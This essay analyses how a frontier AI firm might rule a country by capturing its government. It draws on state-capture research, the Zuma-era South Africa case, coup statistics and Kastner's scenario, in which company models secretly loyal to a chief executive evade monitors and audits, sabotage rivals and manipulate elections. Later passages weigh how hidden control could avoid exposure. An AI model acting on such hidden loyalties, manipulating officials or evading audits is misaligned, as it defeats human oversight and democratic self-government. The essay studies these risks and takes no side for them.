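# How an AI Firm Could Rule Through a Captured State Instead of Replacing It

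## What it would mean for an AI firm to rule without replacing the government

Frontier AI firms build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI worry that one of these firms, or the people who run it, could gain power over a whole country. In the more familiar scenario, the firm or its leaders openly replace the government through a coup or declared takeover. In a less familiar one, the government stays in place. Elections are held on schedule, courts sit, and ministries issue rules, but the firm decides what the rules will be. Political scientists call this state capture, meaning private control over a state's basic rules and decisions while its offices remain formally public.

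An AI firm would rule without replacing the government if it decided the questions it cared about and officials carried out those decisions under their own names and seals. The constitution would stay as it was, so nobody could point to a day when the government fell.

An AI firm could rule without deciding everything. It may care a great deal about chip supply, power plants, military contracts and merger law, and not at all about divorce or school calendars. It would still rule if the government ran its schools freely but took its AI policy, its energy policy and half its foreign policy from the firm. Officials need not be bribed, or even know what is happening. But ruling requires more influence than persuading a minister who could easily have refused, which is only successful lobbying. The firm rules when officials cannot in practice refuse it on the questions it cares about, or when they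 never come across a reason to.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

An apartment building illustrates the distinctions that the claim relies on. The owners elect a board, and under the bylaws only the board may hire contractors, set the monthly charge and approve repairs. Its members have day jobs and meet one evening a month. A managing agent collects the quotes, keeps the accounts and knows where the pipes run. At each meeting, the agent gives the board a single recommendation with the paperwork ready, and the board signs it.

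The board has formal authority, the legal right to decide, while the agent has real authority, effective control over what the board decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), introduced these terms. It observes that shareholders have limited control over their directors, that executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects, and that a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. Power in general can also be de jure, assigned by law and office, or de facto, which comes from money, force, organization or knowledge. The agent's de facto power comes from his knowledge of the pipes and his control of the accounts, and it gives him real authority over repairs.

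A sovereign holds the position in a country that the board holds in the building. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory, where authority is a right to command and not merely an ability to make people do things. By that definition, a firm that ruled through officials would not be sovereign over the country, just as the agent is not sovereign over the building. The firm would have effective control over decisions that someone else has the right to make, which is why it would need the officials. The same entry allows that an authority can be sovereign over some matters and not others. Many members of the European Union, for example, govern their own defense but not their currency or trade policy. Hidden control could also be limited to certain matters.

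Real authority without formal authority is common, and most of it is harmless. As Aghion and Tirole describe it, a superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but refrains if the subordinate knows much more and their aims don't conflict too much. A board that signs whatever the agent gives it may just be saving time. The agent starts to look like a ruler in two situations. In one, the board discovers that he has been hiring his cousin at double the price and wants to stop him, but can't because nobody else can run the boiler or read the accounts. In the other, the board never finds out, because everything it knows about the building comes from him. Both situations recur in the stories that follow, with an AI firm in the agent's place.

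### A chief executive behind the president

The most detailed of these stories is Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published on October 21, 2025. It is an offshoot of the *AI 2027* scenarios and comes from the same group, the AI Futures Project. Its main character is the chief executive of a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In the summer of 2027, he fears that the government will recognize AI's importance and push him aside, so he has an AI system train a secret loyalty to him into the company's models. AI systems already do most of the work and much of the monitoring by then, and neither the company's monitors nor a later government oversight committee detects the loyalty.

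Early in 2028 the company's AI and the oversight committee lobby for a single national AI project, arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China. The President invokes the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry for national defense, and in effect closes the rival projects and hands their computing power to OpenBrain. Later that year the AI spreads through the economy, the government and the military, and ambitious people all ask it for advice. It writes better speeches for the executive and his allies than for others, sabotages his rivals at pivotal moments, and tilts social media in his favor. A politician close to the executive wins the presidential election and makes him a special advisor.

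The executive could now stage a coup using flaws that the AI has hidden in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, but he doesn't, because in Kastner's judgment a coup would cause needless turmoil and resistance. Instead he replaces the president's advisors one by one with people loyal to him and becomes "a shogun-like figure", after the military rulers who governed Japan in the emperor's name. The president keeps legal authority but has no real power. When China wants to divide Earth and space into spheres of influence, its diplomats first reach an agreement with the executive, and the two presidents then shake hands on it at a ceremony. When Congress passes a disastrous law, it backs down at his urging. The public gradually learns who is in charge, first as a joke and eventually as a settled fact. Kastner leaves open whether Congress and the presidency survive in a ceremonial role or the executive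 eventually takes the title too.

The visible steps in this sequence appear lawful. A president signs an order, voters choose a candidate, and a new president picks his staff. This makes the story a good illustration of the claim, but it also means that the outcome depends largely on hidden actions.

Kastner lists four assumptions:

- Developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.
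- Checking what goals a system actually has remains harder, so nobody detects the loyalty.
- One company in one country holds a commanding lead.
- The executive of that company is hungry for power and acts when he gets the chance.

Kastner concedes that the two technical assumptions are in tension. If nobody can tell what goals an AI system has, it is hard to see how its developer could have made sure they were the right ones. The executive would also have to gamble on the system's loyalty, because a system that serves him would look the same from outside as one that is using him until it can discard him. Kastner also thinks the alignment assumption may well be false, and that an executive's takeover becomes less likely if alignment turns out to require a slowdown coordinated by the government, because officials would then be closely watching what happens inside the company.

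Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. Kastner notes that a loyalty need not be fully hidden. An executive could write it vaguely into the document that sets out how the company's models should behave, and rely on the people who notice to be loyal or afraid. The executive might not even need built-in loyalty, only far better access to the strongest systems than anyone else has. The assumption of a large lead is harder to give up. Kastner grants that a single group has more trouble acting against government and civil society if several developers stay within reach of each other.

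Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI systems don't seize control themselves. Someone who gave AI takeover a 40% chance would multiply these figures by 0.6, for an overall range of 1.2% to 12%. The figures cover every route to dictatorship, including military force, so they are not estimates of rule through a captured state. They also exclude takeovers by a small group, and including those would raise them. All of them are the team's guesses, and the published text gives no model behind them.

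Readers of the AI Futures Project post, which Kastner also put up on a discussion forum, questioned the political mechanism. One doubted that small nudges could multiply the executive's odds by more than about ten, which would raise a one-in-a-thousand chance to only about one in a hundred. Many people push hard to hold power, this reader argued, and it is difficult to shift the balance among them by much without the losers noticing something nefarious. Another saw no account of how an AI gets from swaying large groups to making a particular person do a particular thing. Kastner replied that the nudges would be personal and coordinated, that the AI would be extremely well informed about what each actor wants, and that the executive starts with more prestige than a random candidate. The first reader then conceded much of the point, saying that with an AI "wildly superhuman" at politics, success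 seemed more likely than not. So the disagreement is mostly about how much political skill an AI system can have and how much such skill can achieve. If the AI were merely very good at politics, the quiet version of the story would be hard to sustain, because the executive would have to act openly enough for rivals to organize against him.

### Elections that stop mattering

In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a scenario that doesn't require anyone to plot a takeover. The United States still holds elections, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, increasingly using big technology companies' AI systems, which favor those companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising larger handouts. Voters go along because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few people decide foreign policy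 and investment, and shape what the public hears and believes.

Workers today have leverage because they can strike and because governments need their taxes. Hadshar expects AI eventually to do most or all human work, which would remove both sources of leverage. She said that if AI stayed at the level of current systems forever, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power. Her interviewer objected that people would hardly let anyone roll back rights that earlier generations fought for. Hadshar agreed that the vote would probably survive, but she fears it would stop affecting outcomes. This could happen without anyone deceiving voters, for instance if they voted on the size of handouts and ignored the checks on whoever pays them.

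The 80,000 Hours article *Extreme power concentration*, also by Hadshar, gives an invented example that is closer to Kastner's. Two companies, Apex and Paradox, come to dominate American AI. Apex holds three of nine seats on a government council that oversees all AI development, and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisors. When the two companies plan a merger that would give them 60% of the computing power behind American AI, the president proposes to block it. The council's economic models, which run on Apex technology, forecast collapse and a Chinese lead if he does, and he drops the idea. By 2035 the executives of both companies could seize the council outright, but they don't need to, because their systems draft most proposals and evaluate the options.

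The merger episode resembles the apartment board case. The president has the formal authority to say no, and nothing in the story suggests that anyone threatens him. But he bases his decision on a forecast he can't check, from a supplier with a stake in the answer.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research report on how companies use their most advanced AI systems internally, briefly raises a similar possibility. It distinguishes deliberate seizures of government power from unintentional ones. In the unintentional case, governments come to depend on highly capable AI for critical operations, and the companies that control it accumulate political power. These companies might advise governments through "oracular" internal systems and gradually displace democratic institutions as the places where a society makes its decisions. The report gives no example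 of this happening, but it separates dependence from intent, which Kastner's story combines.

### Three versions of the claim

These accounts describe different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

In Kastner's version, one firm rules deliberately. This requires a lasting lead over its rivals and leaders who mean to use it. Internal messages, altered training data, or models that favor the firm's leaders in an independent auditor's tests would be direct evidence of intent. A run of decisions in which officials dropped their own stated aims after taking the firm's advice, always to the firm's benefit, would also support this version. Rivals that keep catching up would count against it, as would a lasting government victory over the firm on something the firm badly wants. Clean audits would be weaker evidence against it than one might hope. In Kastner's story, the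 audits find nothing because the system is more capable than the tools testing it.

**Rule by several firms** is the version in the Apex and Paradox story. No single company has to be indispensable, but the companies have to want the same thing on the questions that matter, or strike bargains over them. The test is how they behave when their interests differ. If officials can play one supplier off against another, and do, the state still rules. If the firms fight over contracts but always win on the matters where their interests align, such as taxes on AI or limits on building data centers, that supports the claim that they rule. But officials may share the firms' view for their own reasons, so stronger evidence would be cases where officials or voters plainly preferred something else and failed to get it.

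**Drift that nobody planned** covers Hadshar's gradual version and the unintentional case in Stix and colleagues. A search for plotters would find none in these cases, which would prove little. The relevant evidence is how much public revenue comes from AI companies, how often officials overrule AI advice, and whether an agency could still do its work if it switched an AI system off. Hadshar offers oil states as a rough comparison. She estimates that oil brings in about 30% of revenue in Norway, which remains a democracy, and about 70% in the Gulf states. Norway's strong institutions may be able to withstand that much oil money, or 30% may be too little to break them. These two explanations lead to opposite forecasts for a country that gets almost all its revenue from AI.

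The word "rule" also fits drift poorly. If officials follow a firm's systems and nobody at the firm wants anything in particular from them, the government has lost control of its decisions but no one else has taken it. The firm has the means to rule but isn't using them. It could quickly start using them if a new chief executive takes over or a regulation threatens the business. Kastner's executive similarly secures the machines' loyalty first and decides later what to do with it.

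## What counts as a captured state

Researchers began writing about state capture in the 1990s while studying the countries that emerged from the Soviet bloc. These countries were redistributing property and redrafting their basic laws at the same time, so a firm that influenced the drafting could benefit for many years. *Seize the state, seize the day*, a World Bank paper from 2000 by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, distinguishes three things that firms did there. State capture meant shaping the basic rules by privately paying officials and politicians, influence meant shaping those rules without paying, and administrative corruption meant bribing officials over how they applied existing rules.

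*State Capture in Transition*, a later submission by Hellman and Kaufmann to a South African inquiry, classifies bribes by what they buy, regardless of size. A large bribe that exempts a firm from a regulation is administrative corruption, as is the small bribe a driver gives a policeman. Capture begins when the firm pays to shape the regulation itself.

By these definitions, an AI firm that steered ministers through its advice, or through their dependence on its systems, would have influence over the state but would not have captured it. Using a 1999 survey of firms, Hellman and his coauthors found that influence tended to belong to large established firms with formal ties to the state, while newcomers paid officials instead. A firm that advises government councils and runs government software looks more like the established firms.

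Later definitions don't require a payment. Hellman and Kaufmann told the inquiry that capture can often be legal, because an elite that shapes the laws also decides what they permit, for instance in campaign finance. R4D's *State Capture Matters* defines capture as undue influence by powerful individuals or corporations over laws, policies and institutions, to their own advantage and at society's expense. This would cover the AI firm if its influence counts as "undue", a question that earlier definitions settled by requiring a bribe.

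*State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023) widens the concept in another way. Captors may control how the state makes its rules, how officials carry them out, and the bodies that hold power to account.

- **Making rules.** In Hungary, Viktor Orbán used a parliamentary supermajority to rewrite the constitution and restrict what the constitutional court could hear.
- **Carrying them out.** Captors place allies in ministries, regulators and state-owned companies. Some governments appoint people only in an "acting" capacity, so that they must keep proving their loyalty. Such appointees often anticipate what their patron wants, which means nobody has to give an order and investigators find little to prove.
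- **Holding power to account.** The targets here include judges, prosecutors, auditors and journalists. Sri Lanka's Rajapaksa government took away the anti-corruption agency's power to start investigations.

Politicians led the capture in many of the recent cases that Dávid-Barrett discusses, including Hungary, so those cases are weak evidence about what a company could do. Brazil is a closer example. A coalition of parties gave the president its votes, and in return he let it fill posts at the state oil company, Petrobras, and elsewhere. The appointees awarded overpriced contracts to the construction company Odebrecht, which paid kickbacks to them and to the parties. Odebrecht organized itself to mirror the government, so its chief executive dealt directly with the president and its lower-ranking employees dealt with officials of matching rank.

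### Telling capture from its neighbors

Lobbying is the hardest case to distinguish from capture. Dávid-Barrett defends it as useful because lawmakers can't foresee every effect of a bill and need the affected groups to warn them. She thinks it looks corrupt when lobbyists rely on money more than evidence, or meet officials behind closed doors. An AI firm that openly gave a ministry the only forecast the ministry had would show neither sign. It is more useful to call the firm's influence lobbying if the officials could have checked its case and refused it with bearable consequences.

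Whether a bribe counts as capture depends on whether the payer has to pay again next time. For example, a builder who picks the chief inspector gets all the later permits as well as the one that bribing an inspector would have bought.

The idea of regulatory capture is older than that of state capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. State capture extends further, to constitutional reform, senior appointments, public money and the rules for the press. Capturing an agency falls short of capturing the state if another part of the state can still overrule that agency. For example, airlines have captured only an agency if the aviation regulator does whatever they want but the legislature can rewrite its mandate and the courts can strike down its rulings.

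Outsourcing by itself gives a private company work to do but leaves the decisions with the government. *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025), a policy analysis of Washington's reliance on technology companies, distinguishes outsourcing from capture in this way, but also argues that outsourcing can create the conditions for capture. The test is who can change the company's instructions. A company that runs a ministry's payroll has captured nothing if it must comply when the ministry tells it to pay people differently.

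A coup changes whose signature makes an order valid, so soldiers and clerks end up obeying someone who had no right to command them under the old constitution. In a captured state, orders are still valid because the minister signs them.

### South Africa under Jacob Zuma

South Africa has one of the fullest records of a captured state. Jacob Zuma was president for almost nine years, until early 2018. The Guptas, a business family close to him, won dubious contracts from three state companies: the railway operator Transnet, the electricity supplier Eskom and the arms maker Denel. A public inquiry, the Zondo Commission, connected contracts from 2012 to 2016 with at least 7.34 billion rand in kickbacks, according to Daily Maverick's *Salim Essa* (2026). The money went to companies owned by the Guptas or by Essa, an associate who allegedly brokered many of the deals. Essa now lives in Dubai,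 and prosecutors have never charged him over the commission's findings.

The family needed pliable officials. The commission found that such officials held key posts and that procurement had become a tool for looting, the news site TechCentral reported. Dávid-Barrett describes how the captors also discredited the tax authority, a watchdog that might have asked why some people spent so much more than they declared. The commission's last volumes also covered the intelligence service, the public broadcaster, Parliament and the ruling African National Congress (ANC), according to Daily Maverick's *Here you go* (2022). Zuma had his own reasons to help, because past corruption scandals had implicated him and he wanted protection from prosecution. It is therefore hard to say how far the Guptas captured him and how far he used them.

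Most of this concerns how officials carried out rules and who could hold them to account. The commission's mandate covered appointments, procurement and the diversion of public money, and the Guptas seem to have wanted contracts much more than new laws. South Africa therefore clearly fits Dávid-Barrett's framework but is an awkward fit for the 2000 definition. Hellman and Kaufmann declined to judge the case because neither had studied the country.

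The exposure began with Thuli Madonsela, then the Public Protector, an independent official who investigates government misconduct. She opened an investigation in March 2016 and finished her report on October 14, her last day in office. Zuma asked a court to block its release and lost, as the law firm Pinsent Masons recounts, and the report came out on November 2. Madonsela had lacked the time and money for a full investigation, so she called for an inquiry under a judge whom the Chief Justice, not the president, would choose. Journalists also obtained a trove of emails, the GuptaLeaks, which suggested that Essa was a pivotal figure in the network.

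Zuma fought the inquiry in court as well. In December 2017 the high court ruled that Madonsela's remedy bound him, and the next month he announced the commission that would investigate him, according to Daily Maverick's *Lessons from Zondo teach the Madlanga Commission to catch corrupt cops* (2026). The ANC forced him to step down a month later to limit the damage to the party, Gulf Times reports. The commission heard more than 400 days of testimony and announced in January 2022 that "state capture has been established".

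The arrangement failed because the captors never controlled the courts or the Public Protector, and because Zuma's party could remove him. Repairing the damage has taken much longer. By July 2026, the commission's evidence had led directly to only three significant convictions, although investigators had recovered more than 16 billion rand. South Africa has been trying to extradite two of the Gupta brothers since 2022. The country still lacks an independent agency to fight corruption in procurement (Grange, 2026, *No procurement watchdog body yet, four years past State Capture report*).

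The Guptas had little that the state needed. Other firms could have supplied Transnet and Eskom, and the family's position depended on one politician. A frontier AI firm could have systems that ministries use every day and can't easily replace, and knowledge that officials can't check, so its influence could survive a change of president. Späth and Molinero Junior argue that even the United Fruit Company and the big oil companies never had this kind of influence over the US government, because it didn't depend on their technology to operate.

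But the Guptas had a president who needed protection, and state-owned companies with large budgets and compliant managers. An AI firm might find neither in the United States. The family and its associates could also move abroad with their money, whereas a firm can't move its data centers when a court rules against it.

### When capture amounts to rule

The Guptas took a great deal from the South African state, but saying they governed the country would be an exaggeration. Three things help distinguish capture from rule: how many policy areas the captor controls, whether it prevails when officials object, and whether officials could reverse the arrangement.

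| | Policy areas | When officials object | Could officials reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favored contractor | None, only contracts | The contractor gives way | Yes, at the next tender |
| Captured regulator | The rules for one industry | The industry wins inside the agency and can lose outside it | Yes, with a new law or new leadership |
| The Guptas under Zuma | State companies' contracts and some appointments | The family did well while Zuma could protect it | Yes, by removing Zuma, though repairs took years |
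| Captured government | Most areas the firm cares about, including its own oversight | The firm wins, even against ministers and the legislature | Only at a cost that no official will bear |

To rule, a firm must score high on all three dimensions, at least on the questions it cares about. A city can't quickly replace its water company, but the company doesn't rule the city if it obeys the city and charges the prices the city sets. A tobacco company might defeat every health minister for thirty years and have no say in anything except tobacco. A president's closest friend could have influence in ten ministries and lose it all when the president dies.

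Which areas of government a firm controls matters more than how many. A firm that controlled only merger law, election rules and its own safety inspections would be in a stronger position than one that controlled farming, fisheries, sport and tourism, because it could use its three areas to protect its power.

The second dimension is hard to observe. Officials who expect to lose may stop objecting, and appointees who anticipate the firm's wishes never object. A record without conflicts therefore doesn't show that the firm lacks power.

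Reversibility depends partly on how long replacement takes compared with how long officials serve. Suppose a ministry could replace the firm's systems in six years, but each minister expects to serve for three. Every minister will find it easier to keep the firm happy than to start replacing its systems, so the ministry never replaces them even though it could.

### Is capture just a name for policies one dislikes?

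People often call a policy captured because they lost the argument over it. They also use the word to support opposite conclusions. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, warns that large technology companies will shape any AI-specific laws, and therefore prefers general law such as contract and tort. Späth and Molinero Junior also fear capture by large technology companies, but they want governments to run core functions on publicly accountable infrastructure. Both warnings could be correct, but using the word "capture" isn't enough to support either.

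One response is to talk about crime instead, since courts can test a criminal charge. Holland (2026) writes in *Beyond State Capture* that a newer South African inquiry has shifted the debate this way by treating grand corruption as organized crime. Holland sees value in this for reforming institutions. The criminal approach would be a poor fit for an AI firm that gained its position through lawful contracts and good advice.

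Dávid-Barrett takes up a complaint by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two scholars of regulation, that researchers too often look at who gained from a policy and infer that the winners arranged it. An industry can benefit from a rule it never asked for, because policies have unintended effects. To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss want evidence that the industry acted, that it meant to shift the policy, and that its actions caused the shift.

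Suppose a minister grants data centers cheap electricity. Someone who thinks households should get electricity first might call this capture. To support that charge, he would have to name the captor and say what it did, for example that it wrote the ministry's demand forecast. He would also need reason to think the minister would otherwise have decided differently, and a standard other than his own opinion about electricity, such as what the minister had promised or what the law required her to protect. If she won an election on a promise of cheap power for data centers, the charge looks weak.

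A drawback of requiring intent is that it excludes unplanned drift. It also excludes officials who side with an industry simply because they admire its people, unless the industry has cultivated that admiration. However, a firm doesn't have to intend to rule the country. It meets the requirement if it notices that a ministry is in no position to refuse it and uses this to stop a tax.

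## Why legitimacy and risk might favor capture

A firm strong enough to push a government aside might still prefer to leave it standing, as Kastner's fictional executive does. The case for that choice has four premises:

1. People obey lawful officials at little cost to whoever directs those officials, but obey usurpers only at a high cost.
2. An open seizure of power risks everything at once, while a firm can build influence in steps and abandon it.
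3. Informal control delivers most of what the firm wants.
4. Informal control lasts.

If all four hold, a firm that could either openly replace a state or capture it would usually choose capture. The argument doesn't show that any firm could capture a state, or that the firm's leaders would want to.

### Obedience is cheaper for lawful rulers

The German sociologist Max Weber argued that fear and self-interest are too unreliable to sustain a ruler for long, so rulers also try to make people believe in their right to command. In modern states, people attach this belief mainly to rules and offices. A clerk carries out the minister's order because she is the minister, and he will do the same for her successor. Whoever steers the minister therefore gets the clerk's obedience too, without persuading or paying him.

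Tax collection shows how much easier it is to rule through an existing state than to replace it. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi described paying taxes as "quasi-voluntary compliance". Taxpayers choose to pay when they think the government keeps its side of the bargain and other people are paying too, although the government punishes those it catches refusing. Suppose a country has ten million taxpayers and five thousand inspectors, who can pursue some cheats but not everyone. If a chief executive declared himself head of state and demanded the year's taxes, many people would wait to see what their neighbors did, and the inspectors would have to decide whether they worked for him. If he instead had influence over the finance minister, the minister could collect the same money through the existing tax system.

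A firm would struggle to build legitimacy of its own. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) treats legitimacy as depending on whether the people living under a power recognize it as rightful, and argues that good performance doesn't guarantee this. Meta, for instance, set up a court-like Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. In Abiri's view, such procedures can make the decisions less arbitrary, but they can't justify Meta's executives having that power. An elected minister can justify her power by pointing to her election, and a firm that acts through her benefits from that justification.

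Judging by recent polls, few Americans would welcome a frontier AI firm as their ruler. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, only 5% of respondents thought that organizations representing their interests were driving AI development, and 47% thought the opposite, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. The share who believed AI did more harm than good in daily life had risen to 55%, from 44% in April 2025. In a May 2026 survey described in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging AI use to gain more power. By September, people still tended to doubt that the companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

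These polls measured trust in companies, not willingness to obey one that took over. Americans also distrust the institutions whose legitimacy the firm would borrow. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from an advisory firm, reports a survey of registered voters in which 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. When asked which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure. The distrust of Congress weakens the premise less than it might seem to, because most people who despise Congress still accept that its laws bind them and so file their tax returns.

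The Roman emperor Augustus is the classic example of a ruler who kept the old forms of government. His adoptive father, Julius Caesar, became dictator for life in 44 BC, and a group of senators killed him within weeks. Augustus won the civil wars that followed, and in 27 BC he announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people. The Senate gave him command of the provinces where most of the legions were stationed. He later refused the title of dictator, and he claimed in an account of his career that he had no more official power than his colleagues in each office. Elections and Senate debates continued, and he ruled until he died of old age in AD 14.

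Augustus's reign shows that preserving institutions can make one man's rule easier to accept. But he had already defeated his rivals, and he commanded an army. The institutions helped him keep power he had won by force, so his example provides little evidence of whether a firm could gain power through them. Romans could also see that he was in charge, which suggests that a ruler may benefit from preserving lawful institutions even when the public knows who controls them.

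People do sometimes obey usurpers readily. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explained the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory of coups. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and avoid a bloodbath, so a plotter's main task is to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. He seizes a radio station, announces that the generals support him, and takes a few important buildings. If nobody objects, each unit concludes that the others have accepted the new regime. Once the military seems united, the rest of society has little reason to resist.

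On this account, a usurper can win obedience without anyone believing he has a right to rule, but he may have trouble keeping it. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The country couldn't function well once people no longer wanted to cooperate. Premise 1 therefore applies better to the years after a coup than to its first week.

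Advanced AI more directly threatens the premise that a ruler needs other people's cooperation. As Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out, even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. If AI systems and robots could do these people's jobs and were loyal to one person, that person would no longer need their consent. Strikes would stop working, and a ruler could replace the allies who helped him take power. Legitimacy saves the ruler money and trouble only while he needs people who could refuse him. He might still need foreigners, though. If his country buys chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, those governments might cut off a usurper.

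### One large gamble or many small steps

Coups succeed about half the time. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. An updated version of their data contains 491 attempts and 245 successes, according to the analysis *coups and regimes*. The totals may change again, since Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that substantial revisions were coming.

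This rate isn't a good estimate of an AI firm's chances. Powell and Thyne define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, so an attempt by a firm's chief executive without allies in the state wouldn't appear in their data. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, which is too short to show whether anyone can govern. Plotters also tend to wait for a good opportunity, and far fewer would probably succeed if they launched coups at random moments.

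The success rate of coups also depends on which events researchers count and which regions they study. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. In Powell and Thyne's original data, more than two-thirds of attempts took place in Africa and the Americas. Europe had 12, of which four succeeded.

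Recent trends are unclear too. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of 18 coup attempts since 2003 had succeeded, while Pew Research Center, using a different count, reported in 2017 that only a quarter of that decade's 24 attempts had. An outsider moving against an established democracy would probably succeed less than half the time, unless AI changed the odds.

An example with invented numbers shows how risk favors capture. Suppose an open seizure pays 100 if it succeeds and costs 100 if it fails. Capture pays only 60, because the firm has to leave some matters to others, but it succeeds with probability 0.8. If it fails, the firm loses 10 in wasted effort and bad publicity. Capture is then worth:

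0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 10 = 46

If *p* is the chance that a seizure succeeds, the seizure is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. This is zero when *p* is 50% and exceeds 46 only when *p* is above 73%.

The table changes one assumption at a time. All of its numbers are invented too.

| Change to the example | Value of capture | Seizure is better above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 73% |
| Capture succeeds only 40% of the time | 18 | 59% |
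| Failed capture costs 100, the same as a failed coup | 28 | 64% |
| Successful capture pays 30 | 22 | 61% |
| Ruling unwilling people takes 50 off the payoff from seizure | 46 | 97% |

Making capture much worse lowers the threshold only moderately, because a failed seizure is so bad for the firm. The threshold stays above 50% as long as capture is worth anything. The last row, which represents premise 1, has the largest effect. The original example treats seizing a country and governing it afterwards as the same achievement, although governing can take more resources.

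Advanced AI could weaken both premises. It could raise the chance of a successful seizure well above 73%. At 90%, seizure is worth 80 and capture still 46, so premise 2 no longer favors capture and the argument depends on premise 1. If ruling unwilling people takes 50 off the payoff, seizure is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35, and capture is again the better option. But if AI also replaces most of the people who might refuse to cooperate, ruling unwilling people might take only 10 off the payoff, and seizure would be worth 71.

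The other part of premise 2 is that a firm can abandon influence without losing much. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer writes that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election and received sweeping authority over the federal government. Musk left his government role in May 2025 and soon quarreled publicly with Trump, but he kept his companies and his freedom. By contrast, *coups and regimes* notes that the leaders of a failed coup risk prison, exile or death.

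Some forms of capture are harder to abandon than others. An executive who has trained a secret loyalty into his company's models can't undo having done it, and investigators might find the altered training data years later. He avoids the risk of an open coup, but discovery could also ruin him. Premise 2 therefore fits a firm that gains influence through advice and contracts much better than it fits Kastner's executive.

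### What informal control can deliver

A frontier AI firm needs things that governments control, including permits for data centers, access to electricity, and export licenses. Bremmer argues that technologies such as AI can't grow to full scale without state support, and that this is one reason some technology leaders went from wanting to escape the state to trying to capture it. A captured ministry can grant permits and licenses that courts and foreign governments recognize. After an open takeover, the firm could issue the same documents, but other countries might ignore them.

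Informal control doesn't bring the title, the public glory or the freedom to change any rule at will. Someone who wants these for their own sake might value capture at much less than 60. A firm's managers can more easily do without formal rule if they mainly want to build large models without interference.

A firm that only wants profit has little need to rule. It can lobby for lower taxes and accept an occasional defeat, as most companies do, so there is good reason to doubt that AI firms will naturally try to govern. But if the government threatens something essential to the firm, such as its existence as a single company or its permission to train new models, the firm has a reason to make sure officials can't refuse it, though only on those few questions. Its chief executive may also want power that does nothing for the shareholders, and the board may be unable to stop him.

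A second problem with puppets is that the firm needs officials with real legal powers, and they can use those powers against it. The East India Company installed rulers in Bengal who then disobeyed it. An official can also stay loyal but ask for more in return. If a president could destroy an arrangement worth 60 to the firm with one speech, he could demand almost 60 to keep quiet.

The firm can resist such demands if several politicians want its support, because it can offer that support to one who demands less. The president may also have reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of prosecution or of losing services that his government needs. This leverage is weaker if the firm has only one ally, or if replacing him requires an election that its candidate might lose. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible when the firm wants a few specific things that many officials could provide, and least plausible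 when it relies on one powerful person to do many things he dislikes.

### Whether hidden control lasts

A hidden ruler has no way to bind himself that compares with a lawful government's treaties and bonds, which its successors usually honor. If an AI firm secretly promised a general a ministry in exchange for his help, the general couldn't sue if the firm gave the ministry to someone else. People who expect the firm to cheat will demand their reward in advance or refuse to deal with it.

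The firm can solve part of this problem by having the government make the promise, as Kastner's executive does in his deal with China. Other countries can then hold the American government to the deal, whoever arranged it. But the government can't publicly sign the corrupt parts, such as the promise to the general, so for those the firm has to rely on its reputation and on partners who expect to profit from future deals.

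Secret power is also hard to pass on, because an advisor who controls a president through friendship or blackmail can't leave that relationship to an heir. Augustus avoided this problem because his powers had a legal form. The Senate gave his stepson Tiberius a share of them before Augustus died, and the transfer was peaceful. A company has some of the same advantage, since it has a board, shares and rules for choosing a new chief executive. The successor inherits the government contracts and the ministries' dependence on the firm's systems, but not the old chief executive's friendships, and an AI system secretly loyal to the old chief executive might not serve him. Control by a company should therefore last longer than control by one of its leaders, provided it comes from things the company owns.

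Exposure is the greatest danger to premise 4. Anyone who knows about the arrangement could reveal it, and the firm would then lose the legitimacy it was borrowing. Exposure helped end the Guptas' arrangement in South Africa even though a president protected them. An AI firm could reduce this risk by using models to draft the advice, so that fewer people know about the arrangement. But the firm would then depend on its models leaving no trace in logs or outputs that an auditor might study.

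Exposure might also change less than one would expect, as in Kastner's story. If each official's orders are still lawful, a clerk who learns that the firm is behind them would have to disobey his own minister to resist it. Whether exposure ends the arrangement depends largely on whether a court, a legislature or some other body still has the legal power to remove the captors and is willing to use it.

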